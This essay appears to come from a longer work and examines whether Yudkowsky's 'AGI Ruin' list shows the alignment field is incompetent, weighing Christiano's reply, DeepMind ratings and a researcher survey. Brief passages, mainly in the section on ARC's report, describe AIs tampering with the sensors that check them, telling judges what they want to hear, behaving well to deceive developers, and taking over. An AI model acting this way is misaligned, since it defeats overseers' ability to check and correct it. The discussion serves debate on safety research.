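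People can also say in advance how each result would change their minds, as Christiano did. METR (2025) tried something like this with the institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how fast AI would advance under several hypothetical conditions. In another project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Such questions are especially important for testing Yudkowsky's view, because nobody could score his forecast after the extinction he predicts.

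## Can one thinker judge the AI safety field incompetent?

Yudkowsky judged the people working on alignment before forecasts about it could be checked. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, will kill everyone. The first 36 are about the danger and the technical obstacles to alignment. The last seven are mostly about the people working on those obstacles. He concluded that they were failing and that hardly any of them could see it.

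He wrote that he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### The charge

Yudkowsky thought that the AI safety field was making no real progress on the lethal problems and wouldn't recognize progress if it happened. In his account, nearly everyone in the field chooses problems on which they can appear to succeed, publishes a paper and gets funding for more. Another billion dollars would therefore buy mostly noise. He also doubted that anyone could fix this by paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each. They had made their names in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad, but he thought they couldn't do so in alignment, and that the funders couldn't either without him there to evaluate the work.

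Part of his evidence was that he had to write the list himself. He said he had worked out the dangers without anyone's prompting, and nobody else had written them up during the five years or so when he was busy with other things. He also knew of no written plan for surviving AGI, and thought that any civilization likely to survive would have made one decades earlier.

His argument has four premises:

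1. Building AI smarter than people involves problems that will kill everyone unless somebody solves them in time.
2. A competent field would state these problems without Yudkowsky's prompting.
3. The AI safety field did not.
4. Yudkowsky can tell which problems are lethal and which research makes progress on them.

Many researchers accept that the problems are real and dangerous, but that doesn't make the field incompetent, any more than the deadliness of cancer makes oncologists incompetent. The charge also depends on a claim about what competent people would have written by 2022, and on Yudkowsky's ability to recognize good work. If he can't recognize it, the field could have stated the right problems in papers that he dismissed.

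Yudkowsky made a somewhat different charge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*, that chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", covers how ready AI companies are to align superintelligent AI, whether they could get AI to solve the problem for them, and the role of interpretability, or research on what happens inside a model. This charge is less personal than the one he made in 2022. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and he lacked chemistry rather than ability. A field at that stage could be full of able people and still be unprepared, and a reader can consider whether alignment is at that stage without believing that Yudkowsky has better judgment than everyone else. In 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* counted him among those who still fear that there won't be enough time to learn from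 mistakes before AGI.

### Who counts as Yudkowsky's peer

Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it couldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher. His peers had to be able to write it from scratch, unprompted. He allowed that others might have known the same things but been unable to explain them clearly, though he wasn't hopeful about this. He also accepted that some of his analysis was bound to be wrong. But if his only peers are people who could have written the list unprompted, almost nobody's disagreement gives him much reason to doubt any particular point.

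Lewis had warned about critics in this position in 2017. He compared someone whose theory of why experts err leaves them without peers to Moses coming down from Mount Sinai with God's truth for everybody else. His warning concerns how often such people are right, so it can't show that Yudkowsky is wrong, but it does mean that Yudkowsky needs better evidence than a feeling that he understands more than others do.

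Yudkowsky could answer that everyone judges peers by some ability and that he picked a relevant one. He expects humanity to get only one try at running an AI that could kill everyone. If its designers can find only the flaws others point out, a flaw that nobody points out will kill them. It is reasonable to want designers who notice dangers unprompted.

But a person can be good at judging a list of dangers without being good at discovering them. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Inadequate Equilibria* that it is far easier to pick the winner of a race than to win it. Similarly, a mathematician can find the gap in a proof they could never have found themselves. So the ability to write the list unaided may be useful for deciding whom to hire, but it may not be a good test of whose objections to take seriously.

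The test also excludes dissenters automatically. Suppose a researcher is exactly as able as Yudkowsky and has thought about alignment for as long, but believes that 20 of his 43 points are wrong. She would not have written his list, so he would conclude that she wasn't his peer, even though they differed only in opinion. Christensen's Independence principle forbids this. Under it, Yudkowsky may point out that he raised the danger years before most researchers did, but he may not count it against someone that she didn't write down claims she rejects.

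### Three things "incompetent" could mean

Someone who calls the field incompetent could mean that it is off course and won't solve alignment before somebody builds an AI that makes a solution necessary, or that it is incapable and would fail even with decades more. Yudkowsky adds that he can see this and almost nobody else can. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

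Suppose a town has a week to build a flood wall that takes a month. The builders won't finish in time, but they may still be excellent builders. If they are building the wall on high ground, where it isn't needed, and ignore everyone who tells them so, another month won't help. If anybody with a map can see the mistake, the first person to point it out has no special authority on floods.

Each verdict needs its own evidence. To find out whether the field is off course, we have to compare the pace of the work with the time left. To judge whether it is incapable, we need to know whether anyone notices and corrects its mistakes. Yudkowsky's claim about himself depends on how well he has told good research from bad, compared with other people who tried.

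He thought alignment was possible. He wrote that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thought people could work out the textbook's contents themselves, given a century and unlimited retries. He complained that they would get neither, and that the present field wasn't learning.

Yudkowsky based one of his arguments for pessimism on the outside view. Young scientists often attack a hard problem optimistically, ignore the veterans who warn them, and learn that the veterans were right. In 1956, for example, the organizers of a workshop at Dartmouth College thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on getting machines to use language or improve themselves. AI safety has no veterans, and Yudkowsky feared that its first major failure would leave nobody alive to become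 one. He concluded that researchers should adopt a veteran's pessimism now.

This is a good reason to expect the field to be late, but it is weak evidence that the field is incapable. The successors of the Dartmouth researchers did eventually build machines that use language, although they needed more than sixty years and many non-fatal failures to do it.

### Who agrees that the field is off course

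*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers. Asked to rate on a five-point scale their agreement that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, they most often chose "somewhat disagree". They also did not think that existing work covered the range of plausible approaches well. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and 18 percent said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organization.

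AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, now says on its website that under 10 percent of alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. The company works on neglected approaches to alignment, so it benefits when people think the usual ones are inadequate. It found almost all of its participants by posting on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, and about 60 percent of them had been in the field for less than two years. These biases are unlikely to hide an optimistic majority. If optimists had been half as likely as other researchers to take part, and made up 10 percent of respondents, their true share would be about 18 percent.

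The view that the work is not on track is milder than the view that the field is incapable. Roughly two thirds of the researchers also supported pausing or slowing AI development. Some may only want to delay the danger, but presumably many expect alignment researchers to use the extra time well.

People close to the AI companies have made similar admissions. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) appeared on the blog of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. It says newer models are better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it argues that this improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capabilities, and it lists resistance to deliberate attacks among the problems nobody has fully solved.

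The companies also find fault with each other. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety criticized Anthropic for putting too little emphasis on training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for focusing too much on alignment research. A company has a motive to criticize its rivals, so such criticism is weaker evidence than an admission about its own work.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more hopeful. He told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Transformer found that fewer people now expect to have to get alignment right the first time. If the field doesn't have to, it has more chances to learn from its mistakes than Yudkowsky allowed, which is a reason to doubt that it is incapable. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who was worried about the point at which a model becomes so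 powerful that no one could learn from its failure.

Researchers also disagree about how likely disaster is if nobody works to prevent it. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, most people in AI safety think that without a massive effort, AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from ours. Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, disagrees. He has seen no particularly compelling argument that this would happen by default, but he thinks the arguments that it is plausible justify a lot of work on preventing it. If Shah is right, the field may need to achieve much less than Yudkowsky thinks.

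### Christiano's reply

Later in June, Christiano (2022) listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He also accepted much of the case that the field was off course. He thought that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to the most tractable research, and that no existing plan was especially likely to work without a lot of changes.

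But Christiano said that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, and that society had spent very little effort on it. He didn't think MIRI's failures were much evidence that it was hard, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI had failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but Christiano didn't consider this much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable.

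He also thought Yudkowsky was too quick to give up on lines of research after finding a flaw in one version of them. Future researchers can change the details, so a critic who wants to rule out an approach has to consider the best version they might develop. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expected them to learn a great deal before then, for instance by studying AI systems that behave well only to deceive their developers. These arguments count against calling the field incapable, but it could still be badly off course.

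Christiano's last disagreement was about the list itself. He thought it was mostly rhetoric or teaching that collected points people had made before, and he didn't think other researchers should have made writing one a priority. He pointed to more careful work elsewhere, such as a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded, on how to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's, and Christiano thought the others were, if anything, more important.

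One of the ten difficulties is that an AI may tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If its makers reward it whenever a camera shows a diamond in a vault, it can take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Another is that an AI trained on answers that human judges approve may learn to predict what the judges would say, including their mistakes, instead of to say what is true.

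ARC published the report in December 2021, six months before Yudkowsky's list, so at least some researchers had stated serious problems in public without being prompted by it. Christiano helped write the report, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance. He had also been arguing with Yudkowsky about alignment for years, and the difficulties that overlap may partly come from those arguments. The other half is harder to explain this way. And if a peer must be someone who would have written the same document unaided, Christiano could ask whether Yudkowsky would have written ARC's report. If not, neither man would be the other's peer or have to listen to him.

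How much the lack of an earlier list should count against the field depends on how likely a competent field was to write one. For example, you might start out 50 percent confident that the field is competent. If a competent field had a 70 percent chance of producing such a list by 2022 and an incompetent one had a 20 percent chance, the lack of one should lower your confidence to about 27 percent. But if good researchers had little reason to write one, the chances may have been more like 25 and 10 percent, and your confidence should fall only to about 45 percent. These figures are invented, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the first pair.

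People may also keep quiet about things they have noticed. A reader of Christiano's post said they had privately written down their disagreements with Yudkowsky, and that Christiano's list was much the same. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether others had been afraid to express disagreement until Christiano did. Another commenter, on Yudkowsky's own essay, admitted avoiding an important question about strategy, partly because they assumed people better at mathematics and philosophy were already considering it.

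That reader showed the same modesty Yudkowsky had attacked in 2017. A field is in trouble when its members leave hard questions to each other, which supports his complaint that too few people took responsibility. But these two readers had noticed something and said nothing, so their silence didn't show that they couldn't see it.

### How DeepMind's researchers rated the list

That summer, eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team rated all 43 points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives their answers, which were their own and not the company's. The nine points they agreed with most were all about the danger or the technical difficulty. These included the claims that a sufficiently intelligent unaligned AI could easily take over and that some problems will appear only in dangerous situations. None of the nine came from the seven closing points, which the table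 shows. The members were most divided over 16 points and disagreed most with four.

| Point | Yudkowsky's claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | People stay optimistic until they meet hard evidence of difficulty | One comment, mostly disagreeing |
| 38 | The field isn't productive on the lethal problems | Divided; two said it was unclear or they couldn't evaluate it |
| 39 | He doesn't know how to train people to notice lethal problems unprompted | Among the four with most disagreement |
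| 40 | Funders can't just hire geniuses to solve alignment | One comment, unsure, asking what anyone had tried |
| 41 | Core researchers must be able to write the list themselves | Divided |
| 42 | Worlds that survive have a plan, and ours has none | Among the four with most disagreement |
| 43 | Too few people have noticed or understood the risks | Divided |

Most of the team didn't think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. One of them said every existing research field is a counterexample to that requirement. A reader of Christiano's post made the same objection, arguing that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered for themselves that climate change would be a problem.

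Another team member claimed that they could write the arguments on the list that they agreed with, and often already had. The claim that they could is weak evidence, because people easily believe afterward that they could have thought of something. The claim that they often had is better evidence because it could be checked against what the person wrote before June 2022, but the team answered anonymously, so readers don't know whose writing to check.

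The disagreement about a plan was partly about what a plan would have to do. Yudkowsky thought somebody would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a very large step, taken with the help of a powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. This was another of the four points the team disagreed with most. Several of the researchers hoped that people could get through the dangerous period by cooperating, with help from less powerful AI. Someone who expects that won't have the sort of plan Yudkowsky was looking for, and lacking one is a sign of incompetence only if he is right that humanity needs it.

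The ratings may make the team look closer to Yudkowsky than it was, because its members often accepted a statement but thought it mattered less for the danger than he did. Eight people at one company also can't represent a whole field. In a note written after 2023, the survey's organizer said that no other group seemed to have repeated it, and guessed that DeepMind's team still held about the same views or had moved somewhat toward disagreement. By then the team was working on basically all the research the exercise had suggested. That is some evidence against the verdict that the field can't learn, though it doesn't show that the research will succeed.

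### Finding the experts

Lewis would start by looking for the people with the best claim to expertise, and who they are depends on the verdict. Alignment researchers know how their work is going, so they are the obvious people to ask whether it is off course, and they generally think it is. Whether such a young field could succeed with decades more time is a question about how research fields develop. Christiano denied that Yudkowsky had any special expertise in this, but few alignment researchers have studied it either, so there is little expert support for a confident verdict either way on whether the field is incapable.

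Lewis accepts that some people work on questions where they have no close peers. He advises them to imagine many others, at least as reasonable as themselves, considering the same question, and to ask whether these people would agree. Yudkowsky may have had to imagine them in the early 2000s, but he no longer had to by the end of the summer of 2022, when Christiano and the DeepMind researchers had gone through his list point by point. They accepted many of his claims about the danger but few of his claims about who could recognize it.

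These researchers probably share some of their errors, so their agreement counts for less than their number suggests. Many learned about the problem from Yudkowsky or from people he had influenced. If his arguments are mistaken, AE Studio's participants may have picked up the mistake from him, which makes the survey weaker evidence that the field is off course. But his influence makes their disagreements with him stronger evidence, because people who learned a subject from someone are probably, if anything, too ready to believe that he understands it better than they do. The DeepMind researchers had read him closely, and most still rejected his view of who can make progress.

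### Missing expertise or mistaken expertise

When hardly anyone worked on alignment, someone who studied it seriously could soon know more than almost anybody else. Yudkowsky was in that position for years. He could say that expertise was absent, in Lewis's sense, without accusing any expert of error.

Expertise may still be scarce. In 2026 some people argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Others replied that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, and that their more incremental methods might help. A few hundred people is not many for a problem that could kill everyone, which supports the view that the field is off course. But time and money can fix a shortage of people, so the shortage counts against calling the field incapable.

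Yudkowsky claimed that the field's problem went beyond a shortage, since he expected another billion dollars to produce mostly noise. To support this, he would need examples of research that turned out to be worthless but that the field took for progress, preferably long after someone had explained why it wasn't. He criticized several kinds of proposal earlier in the list, but gave no such examples in the seven closing points.

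Other critics instead accuse the field of speeding up AI progress. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable, and helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise argues that much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give people, whether or not the AI escapes their control.

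On this view, the field could do harm by succeeding, because an AI that reliably does what its users want is more useful to everyone, including people who want to build weapons. Someone who agrees with Nielsen may think the field is making things worse, but that doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's claim that the field can't make progress on alignment.

### Incentives on both sides

Yudkowsky uses incentives to explain the field's failure, and some of the evidence fits. The researchers in AE Studio's survey were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Berg and colleagues suspected that people favor this work because it brings quick, measurable and prestigious progress, even though they don't think the field is on track. This looks like one of the bad equilibria in *Inadequate Equilibria*, where people can see that something is wrong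 but nobody gains by changing alone.

If that is what has happened, extra time won't help much until funders and employers reward different work. This gives some support to the view that the field, as now organized, is incapable. It also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that he alone can see the problem. If publication and funding had kept researchers from seeing the problem, as well as influencing their choice of projects, they probably would have told AE Studio that everything was on track, and they did not.

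Lewis would then ask whether the same incentives affect the critic. Researchers at AI companies have salaries, and often shares, that depend on AI development going ahead. Yudkowsky doesn't, which is an advantage when he judges whether their work is good enough. But he has helped MIRI raise money, sold a book about the danger and become famous for his pessimism, so he would have a lot to lose by announcing that the field was doing well. He has also escaped some of the scrutiny that comes with publishing. Christiano complained that many of Yudkowsky's arguments weren't written down in a form others could examine carefully.

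If company researchers are as deluded as some critics think, it should be easy to beat them in technical debates. One person who made this point in 2026 thought MIRI had done worse in such debates than other researchers worried about AI. This is only one person's impression, but anyone who loses arguments to people they consider blinded by self-interest has a reason to reconsider that judgment.

### Whether informed outsiders come to agree

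Lewis advises anyone who thinks they know something the experts don't to publish it and see who changes their mind. Many people have changed their minds about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, now warn that AI could cause human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that DeepMind's safety paper was an admirable effort but that "much more is needed". These views don't require Yudkowsky's near certainty of extinction, and they support his claim that the work is insufficient much better than his claim that the field is incapable.

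Other informed people have read the arguments and rejected them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer and no single text that unified it. Barnett, who had earlier checked Yudkowsky's figures for Japan, runs Mechanize with the other two. The company aims to automate work with AI, so they have a motive to dismiss the danger. Their complaint is still awkward for Yudkowsky. If any competent field would have written his list, people who worry about AI might have adopted it as their standard statement in the three years since he published it.

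Yudkowsky would expect people who can't see the problems to disagree with him, so disagreement alone can't refute his claim to see more than they do. One researcher who had debated Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's post with a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on how many people disagree. Yudkowsky had often said that he found his main ideas hard to explain. The researcher considered his intuitions valuable, but thought that someone who understood those ideas well enough to justify such confidence would find them easier to explain.

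A better test would compare Yudkowsky's judgments of research with how the research turned out. His own list suggests promising large rewards for good work, to be paid once people can tell it was good. He and some of the researchers he criticizes could read 20 pairs of new alignment papers and predict which method in each pair will work better on the next generation of models. Random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. Experiments would decide the answers, so he couldn't object that the judges came from a field that doesn't recognize progress. He could object that success on the next generation is weak evidence about superintelligent AI, but then he would also need to explain how he can already tell which research will work on it.
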